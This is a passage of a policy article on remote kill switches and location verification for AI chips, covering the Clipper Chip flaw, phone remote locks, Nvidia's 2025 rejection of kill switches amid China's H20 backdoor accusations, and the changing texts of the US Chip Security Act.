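The chip then encrypted the whole block with another key that all the chips shared. Police who tapped a call would record the LEAF, undo the outer layer of encryption and read the serial number. They would take the number to two separate agencies, which each held half of that chip's unique key. The police needed both halves to recover the session key and listen to the call, so the government had built in a quorum of two out of two.

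The scheme depended on users sending a genuine LEAF, so a chip refused to decrypt anything until it had received a LEAF that looked valid for the conversation. But the receiving chip didn't have the sender's unique key, so it couldn't check whether the encrypted session key inside the LEAF was the right one. It could check only the 16-bit checksum, which has just 65,536 possible values.

Blaze realised that a user could guess a LEAF that the chip would accept. About one in 65,536 random 128-bit blocks has the right checksum, so the user can feed random blocks to a chip until it accepts one, then send that block with the message. The receiving chip accepts it too, and the conversation goes ahead with strong encryption. A police officer who opens the LEAF finds nonsense where the session key should be. Blaze needed only the chip's standard functions and no secret information, and he called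 the search "a very low barrier even in 1993".

The flaw let users escape the government's access but gave outsiders no new way to listen. The government made this point in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* (June 1994), which quotes Blaze's draft as saying that none of the methods "permit an attacker to discover the contents of encrypted traffic". NIST added that the designers had known and accepted that a determined user could defeat the feature. It also quoted Blaze's figure of 28 minutes for the search, too long to wait before a phone call, and argued that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would buy a different device. That last argument is a strange defence of the chip, since it implies that the criminals the government wanted to hear wouldn't be using it.

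The AI equivalent of Blaze's finding about Clipper would be a data-centre owner making a chip appear to obey the licensing rules while it keeps running without permission. That would make the switch less reliable in an emergency, which lowers *r* in the inequality set out earlier, but it would not change *q*, the added chance of a wrongful shutdown. The finding therefore doesn't show that hackers could seize an AI kill switch, though people usually draw that conclusion from it.

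This particular mistake is also easy to avoid now. Each extra bit in a checksum doubles the work of guessing. At the speed Blaze reported, finding a match for a 64-bit checksum would take roughly 15 billion years instead of 28 minutes, and the digital signatures in current chip proposals are much stronger than that. The more general lesson still applies. The National Security Agency, despite its expertise, designed a security mechanism in secret, and an outsider with a sample soon found a basic weakness in it.

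Looking back on Clipper, Blaze also names the growing database of users' keys as a fundamental problem that better chip engineering could not have solved, because the database would have been a very attractive target for eavesdroppers. This concern is the precursor to the worry about a stolen shutdown key. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997), which has Blaze among its eleven authors, examines the risks and costs of such systems in general. This worry was never tested with Clipper, though. AT&T was the only company to release a full product with the chip, at over $1,000 each, and the scheme faded away before the database became worth stealing.

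The hacking of US phone companies is a better precedent for the critics. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 required these companies to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA said that hackers working for China had broken into several of them and copied, among other things, information that was subject to law enforcement requests under court orders. The hackers were after secrets and did not shut anything down, so the case, like any comparison with encryption, is only a limited guide to the risks of a kill switch. But it does show that hostile outsiders benefited from an access system that the law required companies to maintain.

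The government had warned that without something like Clipper, encryption would defeat its wiretaps. Blaze's retrospective cites the latest official figures when he wrote in 2011, which show that investigators encountered encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in a year and that it never prevented them from getting the evidence. They usually got around it by accessing the messages on a computer before encryption or after decryption. Encrypted messaging has become far more common since then, so the figures would look different today. But the forecast was badly wrong for well over a decade, which is a reason to be wary of confident estimates of *p*, the chance of an emergency that only the mandate would end.

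### Phones, where remote locks mostly work

All of these cases are well known because something went wrong. Power companies operate breakers remotely and employers erase lost laptops every day, and nobody writes an alert about it. The famous attacks show that this kind of hijacking is possible, but we can't use them to estimate its yearly chance, which the inequality requires, because we don't know how many remote controls were never hijacked.

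It is more informative to choose an example by how many people have it, regardless of how it turned out, and smartphone locks are the obvious choice. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013. If someone steals an iPhone and erases it, the phone won't work again until someone enters the owner's Apple password. The owner can also lock or erase the phone remotely. Google and Samsung later added similar features, so well over a billion phones now have this kind of switch.

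The early figures on theft were encouraging. In 2014, New York's attorney general, who had campaigned for the locks, published a comparison of the months before and after Apple's change. In San Francisco, robberies of iPhones fell by 38%, while robberies of Samsung phones, which did not yet have an equivalent lock, rose by 12%. London had a 24% fall for Apple and a 3% rise for Samsung. The difference between brands makes it less likely that street crime was just falling in general, but it also suggests that some thieves may have switched to phones without a lock. The effect didn't last everywhere. London's police recorded more than 100,000 stolen phones in 2024, many of which gangs sent abroad, where a locked phone can still be worth something for its parts.

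People have abused the locks as well. In 2012 hackers talked Apple's telephone support staff into giving them access to the journalist Mat Honan's account, then erased his phone, tablet and laptop. In May 2014 some iPhone owners, mostly in Australia, found their phones locked with a message demanding money, apparently because the blackmailers had obtained their passwords. More recently, thieves in American bars watched people type their passcodes, stole their phones, and used the passcodes to change the owners' Apple passwords and turn off tracking. Apple added a protection against this in January 2024.

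These incidents were nasty for the victims, but each involved one person's devices or a modest number of accounts. No publicly known attack has locked a large share of the world's phones at once. That is a good record for a remote shutoff used on this scale, which criminals have tried to defeat every day for over a decade. It is the best evidence that a remote kill switch need not end in disaster.

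That record doesn't apply directly to AI chips. A thief who learns one phone owner's password can lock only that owner's phones. At Stryker, administrators could use the same basic function, remote erasure, on the whole company's devices, and the result was tens of thousands of dead devices in a morning. A regulator's switch for AI chips would be more like the Stryker arrangement. Apple's record is still somewhat relevant, because its phone locks all depend on central systems that it runs. But phone thieves want to get around the lock, and few criminals would gain anything from locking every phone, whereas a state at war might gain a good deal from turning off its enemy's AI.

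### Who decided there should be a switch

The cases also differ in who wanted the control in the first place, and whose wishes it can override.

| Control | Who decided to have it | Whom it can override |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's remote breakers | The power companies | Their customers |
| Viasat's modem management | The network's operators | Their customers |
| Stryker's remote wipe | The employer | Its employees |
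| The dealership's immobilisers | The dealer | Car buyers |
| Off-switches in smart meters | Energy companies, as part of a change of meters that EU law promoted | Their customers |
| The Clipper Chip | The US government, which pressed companies to adopt it but didn't require them to | People who use encryption |
| Phone locks | Apple at first, and later some US states by law | Thieves |
| Wiretap systems in phone networks | The US Congress, by law | People whose calls the police may tap |

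In the four cases where attackers turned things off, a company had chosen to have the control because it was useful for running the business, so none of them is an example of a legal mandate going wrong. Critics of a mandate can still cite these cases, because attackers can misuse a switch regardless of why it exists, but they have to argue that a legally required switch would be guarded no better.

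A mandated switch might be guarded worse than a voluntary one. A company that chooses to have a remote control can give it up after a scare. The dealership could have stopped fitting the boxes, and an employer can turn off remote wiping if it decides that lost laptops are the smaller problem. A company under a mandate has to keep the switch even if it comes to see it as dangerous, and it may put more effort into satisfying the inspector than into stopping an attacker. Anderson and Fuloria describe this happening with American power stations. Regulators imposed strict security rules on equipment that counted as critical, including any power station that could start up without help from the grid. Some owners of coal-fired stations responded by removing the diesel generators that made this possible, so their stations no longer counted as critical. This made the grid harder to restart after a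 blackout.

Phones are the main example of a legally required shutoff that has gone fairly well, and the owner's right to refuse it helps explain why. California's law, which applied to phones made from July 2015, required makers to offer a lock and prompt the owner to turn it on during setup. The owner could decline or turn it off later. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, still opposed the bill, partly because it did not specify who could trigger the lock. Letting owners opt out suits phones because owners and lawmakers both want to stop thieves. An AI kill switch is meant partly for operators who refuse to shut down their systems, so letting them opt out would defeat that purpose.

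## Why did Nvidia reject kill switches in its chips in 2025?

In the summer of 2025, some US lawmakers wanted Nvidia to build new controls into the AI chips it exported, while China's internet regulator suspected that it already had. David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, responded to both in an August blog post, saying that the chips had no kill switches and should never have them.

### From an American bill to a Chinese summons

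In early May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and physicist, was planning a bill to stop people from smuggling AI chips into China. The US government would track each chip's approximate location, according to PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs*, and might also stop it from starting up in a restricted country, which would be a kill switch.

The bill that reached Congress required only the tracking. Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May. Six days later, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), eight House members from both parties introduced their own version. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the draft avoided any suggestion of a mandatory kill switch and prohibited features that could disable a chip without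 due process. However, a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* said the bill left open the possibility of remote kill switches later. Both descriptions may be fair, since the draft postponed more invasive controls until after a feasibility study.

Nvidia was meanwhile trying to get back into the Chinese market. It had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within US export limits, but the Trump administration blocked its sale in April. In July the administration changed its mind, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the chip's return while visiting Beijing. Asia Times reported that by the end of the month Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, from its Taiwanese manufacturer.

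On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned on social media that some foreign chips might contain backdoors that let their makers control devices remotely. That month, the White House published an AI plan directing officials to explore location checks on advanced chips. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the "backdoor" risks of its H20 chip.

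### What evidence did the regulator give?

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) gave very little evidence of a backdoor in Nvidia's H20 chip. Its statement, which Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates in full, mentioned the American calls for chip tracking, then said US AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". The CAC named no expert, described no test of an H20 and identified no particular flaw. Instead, it told Nvidia to supply supporting material.

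Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company's chips had no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

The claim about tracking had some basis. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, and that researchers had used this to check the location of Nvidia's H100 chips in a demonstration. But the demonstration doesn't show that Nvidia was tracking a different chip in China.

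For remote shutdown, the regulator's case was weaker still. Sastry and colleagues had called such mechanisms highly speculative the year before, which is hard to reconcile with "mature". The security expert Bruce Schneier repeated the accusation on his blog without endorsing it (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). One commenter there quoted the China analyst Paul Triolo as "skeptical" because the announcement had so little detail. Another pointed out that a stop command would never reach a chip in a data centre that blocks outside connections, so the chip would have to either keep running or stop whenever it lost contact. Chinese owners would probably have noticed the second kind of chip fairly soon.

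None of this proves that the H20 had no backdoor. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted in Asia Times, argued that Nvidia's chips contain encrypted areas where someone could add one. That shows only that a backdoor is possible, and one could say the same of many modern processors. But it does point to a real difficulty for Nvidia, because customers can't easily check the company's denial.

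### What happened to H20 sales

The CAC quietly discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips but did not announce a ban, and its summons was not a penalty under Chinese law. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that officials had sent notices to a range of companies, with the strongest warnings about government and national security work. The CAC also told more than a dozen technology firms to halt their H20 purchases, according to Trivium China's *Beijing pressures firms over Nvidia's H20 chip* (2025). On 22 August, Szkutak's *Nvidia reportedly halts production on its H20 AI chips* (2025) relayed a report that Nvidia had told its suppliers to stop work on the chip.

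Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia had no H20 revenue from China in the quarter that ended in July, although the US government had begun to license sales to a few Chinese customers. By late August Nvidia still hadn't shipped any H20s under those licences, according to Capital Brief's *Nvidia warns Trump's demand for 15% H20 revenue cut risks litigation*. The company left the chip out of its forecast for the next quarter, but said it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth if geopolitical problems eased. Any easing did not last. According to a summary of Nvidia's results for the quarter to July 2026 by the financial research firm Hudson Labs, management warned of "effective foreclosure" from China's data-centre market.

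Fear of a kill switch doesn't fully explain China's change of heart. A Financial Times headline from 21 August 2025, included in a Hoover Institution news digest, attributed it to "insulting" remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Geopolitechs explains that Lutnick and the treasury secretary had publicly called the H20 outdated and said that selling it could slow the growth of Nvidia's Chinese rival Huawei. Beijing also wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and US officials wanted 15% of Nvidia's H20 revenue from China. The security worry was probably partly sincere and partly a convenient reason to do what Beijing wanted anyway.

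### What Reber was arguing against

Reber's post for NVIDIA, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, appeared within days of the summons. It attacks proposals for hardware controls that could disable a GPU remotely "without user knowledge and consent". The Chip Security Act proposed to require location checks but not kill switches, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* noted at the time. Reber was therefore responding to an idea in circulation, and perhaps trying to keep it out of later bills, while reassuring customers in China.

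The post also makes its case easier by describing a secret, permanent control. Users would know about a switch required by a public law, even if they couldn't refuse it. The switch could also be in updatable firmware, so a flaw could be patched once discovered. Those of Reber's arguments that still apply to an open, updatable switch matter more for legislation than those that apply only to a secret or unpatchable one.

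### Single points of failure

Reber argues that a kill switch violates the principle of defence in depth, the practice of layering safeguards so that no single weakness can bring down a whole system. If one key or service can stop every chip, an attacker needs to compromise only that key or service.

This is the strongest security argument, and it also applies to an open, updatable switch. Publishing the design doesn't protect the key. An update can replace a stolen key, but only if it arrives before the thief uses the old one, and the update depends on another key that all the chips trust. The argument counts less against designs with fewer single points of failure, such as a system that divides chips among independent groups of key-holders.

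Nvidia already relies on something similar to a single-point control, the key that signs its firmware, so Reber goes too far in calling such controls "always" a bad idea. Nvidia's customers also depend on other shared services. In November 2026 an outage at Microsoft disrupted Outlook, Teams and Copilot worldwide and forced traders to do business by phone and fax, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Microsoft said it was not a cybersecurity incident. Companies accept that kind of risk because they use the service every day. A mandated kill switch is worse for a chip's owner, who takes on the extra risk while most of the benefit goes to other people.

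The post makes the danger sound broad by opening with a list of things that contain Nvidia GPUs, including MRI machines, air-traffic radar systems, self-driving cars, casino machines and game consoles. But a law need not cover all of them. CSIS notes that the draft Chip Security Act excluded consumer hardware and "edge" devices, which process data where people use it instead of in a data centre. A kill switch law with the same limits would not affect casino machines, but it could still affect a hospital that sends its scans to a data centre for analysis.

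### Fixing flaws instead of creating them

According to Reber, established law "wisely requires companies to fix vulnerabilities — not create them". Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, processor flaws that could let one program read another's data. After researchers reported the flaws, governments and companies worked together to deal with them. Reber says nobody questioned this policy until recently.

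Nvidia's post gets the history wrong, and contradicts itself by discussing the Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted. American policy has favoured fixing accidental flaws, but it has also sought some deliberate means of access, as Clipper and the 1994 wiretap law show.

A kill switch also differs from a flaw like Spectre in that someone wants it. Fixing Spectre removes nothing useful, except perhaps some speed. Removing a kill switch would also remove whatever protection it gave in an emergency, so one has to compare the risk of having the switch with the risk of not having it. Reber's statement that there is no "good" secret backdoor doesn't help with that comparison, because a switch set out in a public law isn't secret. Nvidia's argument is stronger against a switch in permanent circuitry, because the company might be unable to repair a flaw in chips it had already sold.

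Nvidia could still face a legal conflict. Geopolitechs notes that China's Cybersecurity Law lets officials fine a company up to 500,000 yuan, roughly $70,000, for failing to deal promptly with security defects in its products. If the United States required a remote shutdown control, the CAC might well treat it as such a defect, and Nvidia could not remove it without breaking American law. This could happen even if Nvidia described the control openly and updated it often. The fine would be trivial for a company with quarterly revenue of $46.7 billion, so the greater risk would be losing permission to sell in China.

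### The Clipper Chip

The post says that researchers found flaws in the Clipper Chip that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software. This is misleading because the flaw Blaze found helped users, not eavesdroppers.

Reber's stronger point is that Clipper created a central weakness, the government's store of keys. That worry also applies to an open, updatable switch, but it repeats the single-point argument. Clipper best illustrates the danger of designing a control in secret and building it into hardware, and a law could forbid both.

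### Remote wipe and the parking brake

Supporters of a GPU kill switch sometimes compare it to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Reber replies that those are optional software features that users control, whereas a hardwired switch would be "a permanent flaw beyond user control". Reber compares a chip with such a switch to a car that the dealer can brake remotely after deciding that the owner shouldn't drive.

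The comparison is less far-fetched than it sounds, because the Austin dealership whose cars stopped starting in 2010 had something very close to this. But Reber combines two separate differences, whether the control is hardwired or in software and whether the user can refuse it. A mandated switch in updatable firmware would not be a permanent flaw, but it would still be beyond the user's control.

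Lack of consent is therefore the part of this argument that applies to any mandated switch. It matters more to the owner's rights than to the risk of hacking, since Stryker controlled its own remote-wipe software and attackers still used it against the company.

### Trust in American technology

Nvidia's last argument is that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology" and damage the country's economy and security. Disclosing the switches wouldn't do much to preserve that trust. A Chinese ministry will not be reassured by documentation showing that Washington can turn off its computers, and it may worry more if the control can be updated, since it has to trust whoever sends the updates. Transformer makes a similar point about location checks, a milder requirement. If foreign governments came to distrust tracked chips, Huawei might gain customers, although its chips were still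 far behind in quality and quantity.

The H20 affair supports Reber up to a point. The CAC warned companies off the chip after an unpassed bill in Congress and a claim from unnamed experts, so even talk of a control may hurt sales. But the chip had no kill switch, and Nvidia lost the sales even though it said so plainly. In 2023 the CAC had also failed the American memory-chip company Micron in a security review, and some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to drop its products. If Beijing wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, a promise not to build kill switches may win back very few customers there.

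Trust might matter more in countries that have no chip industry to protect and are choosing between American and Chinese suppliers. The H20 affair provides no evidence about those countries. The trust argument applies to more kinds of switch than the other arguments do, but most of the evidence for it comes from China, the country with the most other reasons to refuse American chips.

### What Nvidia stood to lose

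Nvidia had a financial reason to oppose kill switches. In June 2025, while the US ban on H20 sales to China was in force, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had taken a $4.5 billion write-down on the H20, which was built for China and would be hard to sell anywhere else. When the ban ended, Nvidia hoped to sell hundreds of thousands of H20s. A law that made Chinese buyers suspicious of its chips could cost it billions of dollars a quarter.

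Nvidia's commercial interest is a reason to check its arguments, which anyone can do, but it doesn't make them wrong. The company also has a commercial interest in preventing hackers from turning off its products. Its interests matter more when it makes statements that outsiders can't easily check. In 2025 Huang said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although journalists and investigators had found a good deal of it. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he did believe people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips in them (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). That change is a reason to want independent tests of the company's claim that its chips contain no kill switch, but it doesn't affect whether a single shutdown key would be dangerous.

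### Nvidia's own location checks

Nvidia and the chip industry continued to resist the Chip Security Act, even as Nvidia developed software that could do part of what the bill would require. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

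In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025 it had joined other groups in asking Congress for a thorough review of feasibility first. "Untested" was an exaggeration, because researchers had already demonstrated location checks on H100s and Google was tracking the chips in its own data centres, as Reuters had reported. But tracking chips in your own buildings is much easier than tracking chips whose owner wants to hide them, so the association's concern about testing at scale was reasonable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that the industry was demanding proof from worldwide use while opposing the use that would provide it. The fund also quoted Nvidia as calling software-based location checks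 "technically feasible to develop".

Foster gave a more pointed account in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 12 November 2026. He said that when safeguards came up in private technical discussions, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", but "they never put anything in writing". Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026), which summarises the interview, adds that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and no document supports his account, but it is consistent with the fund's quotation and with what Nvidia did next.

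On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia was by then under heavy pressure, because Congress was investigating its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm suspected of smuggling, and the Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on access to American chips through data centres in other countries.

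Nvidia's location checks are modest so far. The company says Fleet Intelligence monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, a third of the number in its H20 order of July 2025. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the company gave no start date. It adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best, which can distinguish Malaysia from most of China but not always from Singapore.

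Reporting a chip's location is different from stopping the chip, so the new rule doesn't contradict Reber's claim that Nvidia's chips have no kill switch. It is harder to reconcile with the post's other standard, that software should run "with the user's knowledge and consent". Neoclouds will know about the checks, and the tool is open source, but a company that refuses it may not get its chips. Some partners seem willing to accept that. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a computer supplier with a base in Malaysia, worried that the new US rules would slow down honest customers. But Rudometkin said in Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that if promising to use Fleet Intelligence helped them get approval, "we're going to do it".

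Congress may go further. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defence package. The Chip Security Act is one of three chip-security bills being considered for that package. Foster also plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a licence to operate and to pass a check before it could connect. This would revive the operating-licence part of Foster's plan, which the 2025 bill left out.

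## Is checking a chip's location the same as being able to shut it down?

No, because a chip can support a rough location check without containing anything that could turn it off. Foster's first plan combined the two, and people have debated them together ever since. Whether the Chip Security Act is a kill switch, or a step toward one, depends partly on what a location check involves and partly on the bill's wording, which has changed a good deal since May 2025.

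### How a ping limits the distance

The best-known method is ping-based location verification, which uses *landmark servers* (trusted computers at known places) rather than GPS. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that people can fake GPS signals, and that the real ones often can't get through data centre walls.

A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
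2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends the signature back.
3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature came from the right chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The conversion works because nothing travels faster than light. The signal has to go there and back, so

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

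Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to go from the server to the chip and back, it has 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because the owner might have a faster link than ordinary fibre, such as radio. That raises the limit to 1,500 km.

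Suppose a chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the server checking its location is in Kuala Lumpur. The Chinese island of Hainan is roughly 1,800 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland beyond it. The test is harder to pass near a border. *AI Compute Governance* calculates that the round trip to a point 500 km away takes 5 milliseconds in fibre or 3.3 in a vacuum, so a server 500 km from forbidden territory can be certain a chip is outside it only if the reply arrives within 3.3 milliseconds.

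One server can only place the chip within a circle on the map. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, describes pings to a dozen or more servers in different places.

### Why the chip's key needs protection

Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. A congested network, an indirect cable route or slow software all add time, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance over fibre. A slow reply proves little, because the chip might be in Beijing or next door with a bad connection. The server can repeat the ping and keep the fastest result, which removes some of the error. A fast reply is much better evidence of location, provided it came from the chip.

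A smuggler might try to fool the server by running the chip in Beijing and placing a relay computer in Kuala Lumpur. This fails as long as only the chip has the key. The relay must forward each challenge to Beijing and wait for the signature, so the reply arrives too late. The relay can't prepare signatures in advance, because each challenge uses a random number. But if the smuggler copies the chip's key onto the relay, the relay can sign the challenge itself, and the chip will seem to be in Malaysia.

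This problem may be practical as well as theoretical. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. A smuggler would have that access. Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their method recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests.

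Someone who steals a location key can hide one chip, but can't stop any. In that respect the theft resembles Blaze's flaw in Clipper.

Even if a chip is well protected and reports accurately, a location check doesn't give a regulator all the information it might want. Voltgrid News notes that a ping doesn't show who is using the chip, which matters because a Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) points out that a chip in a crate or warehouse can't reply to a ping.

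### What happens after a failed check

In an ordinary ping scheme, the chip keeps working whatever the result. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper proposing a different kind of tracking, says existing schemes only report whether the chip is in the authorised region. The exporter, the regulator or an inspector then has to act on that report.

Other designs would connect the location check to a shutdown. *5G CATS* proposes a hardware chip with built-in enforcement. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could work out its own location and restrict itself in a country under export controls. This is a form of *geofencing*, which means making a device work only in certain places.

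Because of this connection, an attacker who slows an honest owner's network can cause a wrongful shutdown under geofencing, whereas a late reply to a plain ping leads only to paperwork and perhaps a visit. The security objection therefore applies much more strongly to geofencing, although both begin with the same measurement.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is H.R. 3447, and the Senate version is S. 1705. As introduced in May 2025, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Companies with export licences would have had to report credible information that a chip had moved, gone to a different user or been tampered with.

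The same text also ordered a study of further controls, including "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. That could mean slowing a chip down or turning it off. The Senate bill included the same item but also gave the Defense Department a part in the study. If the Commerce Department judged any of the further controls appropriate, the House bill would have required it to impose them within two years of finishing the study, without another vote by Congress.

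A 15 July draft amendment to the U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025) moved sharply away from this. It apparently deleted the item on modifying chips, and it added a rule that nothing in the Act should be read as directing the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

The draft also listed the mechanisms that would count: pings, regular inspections, an American company's certification that it still controlled the chips, and any other method the department trusted.

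On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. The most detailed comparison with the original bill is *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger who wanted a tougher bill. Rehman found that the deadline for the first requirement had moved from 180 days to one year, and that the department "may" rather than "shall" require further controls. Rehman calculated that, in the worst case, those controls might not arrive until about four years after the law passed.

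The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) is a version of the House bill that its Republican sponsor, Bill Huizenga, offered in June for the annual defence bill. It leaves out the study of modifying chips but keeps the kill switch clause, which is in a list of things the law does not direct the department to do. Much like the July draft, the amendment also lists requiring location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It adds applying the requirements to chips inside the United States, which the July draft did not mention.

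| Version | Deadline for the first requirement | Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Kill switch clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Yes | No |
| Draft amendment, July 2025 | One year | Apparently deleted | Yes |
| Committee version, March 2026 | One year | Probably not | Very probably |
| Defence bill amendment, June 2026 | One year | No | Yes |

The entries for March are less certain because they rest partly on the versions before and after. The clause was in the draft eight months earlier and in the amendment three months later, so it would be odd if the committee had removed it in between.

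The differences also help explain why commentators have described the bill so differently. CSIS found that the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. That description fits the July draft much better than the May bill, but it overstates even the July clause, which does not prohibit anything or mention due process.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The bill is close to becoming law. In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, along with two other bills aimed at China, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Congress has passed the act every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of smaller bills often try to attach them to it.

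Tim Scott's support on 3 December seems to have removed the last obstacle in the negotiations, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and needed only his approval (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The combined text was due within days. Faisal describes the chip security part as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests that pings would still not be the only option.

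The same day, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI. He gave at least a couple of the chip measures up to a 65% chance of passing. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

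Negotiators can still change the wording. The main thing for anyone worried about kill switches to check is whether the final text keeps the clause.

### The security case against the bill

Luke O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, opposed the original bill on security grounds. The center is a policy group that also opposes encryption backdoors. O'Grady's main worry is that American manufacturers sell the same chips at home and abroad, so hackers who found a flaw in the location software might learn the whereabouts of chips in sensitive government, military and business systems. Worse, they might use the flaw to disrupt or disable those chips. Older chips could keep such flaws for years after newer ones no longer had them.

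O'Grady also pointed to the study of modifying smuggled chips and concluded that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch. That goes too far, because studying a modification doesn't mean installing it. But O'Grady had some reason to expect the study to lead to installation. RAND and the Center for a New American Security had both published proposals for controls inside chips in January 2024, and the May text would have required the Commerce Department to impose whatever it found appropriate.

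The rest of the argument is about whether tracking would work and what drawbacks it would have. O'Grady thought that smugglers could evade the checks, and that even an accurate location might reveal little, because a server in Singapore could belong to Google's cloud or to a Chinese shell company. O'Grady also expected tracking to require extra components and more power, which could make the chips less attractive to foreign buyers.

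Some of these objections are weaker now. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes pings as using features that advanced chips already have, which a maker could turn on with a firmware update, and the June amendment does not direct officials to demand hardware changes for location checks. Signing an occasional random number should also take a negligible share of a chip's computing power. The objection about Singapore still holds, because better timing measurements won't reveal who owns a company.

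Supporters of the bill have answered most of the security points. In *The Chip Security Act*, a list of rebuttals, the campaign group CAIS Action Fund argues that ping software could not slow or stop a chip, so a chip would keep working normally even after someone moved it. The group also says that the software would not see what the chip was computing, that it would use secure channels Nvidia already runs, and that the chip's owner would know about the software and control it.

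A location-checking system can still help catch smugglers when the chip's owner controls the software. If the owner turns the software off, the replies stop, which is a reason to investigate. However, the owner must not be able to sign false replies, and preventing that depends on protecting the signing key.

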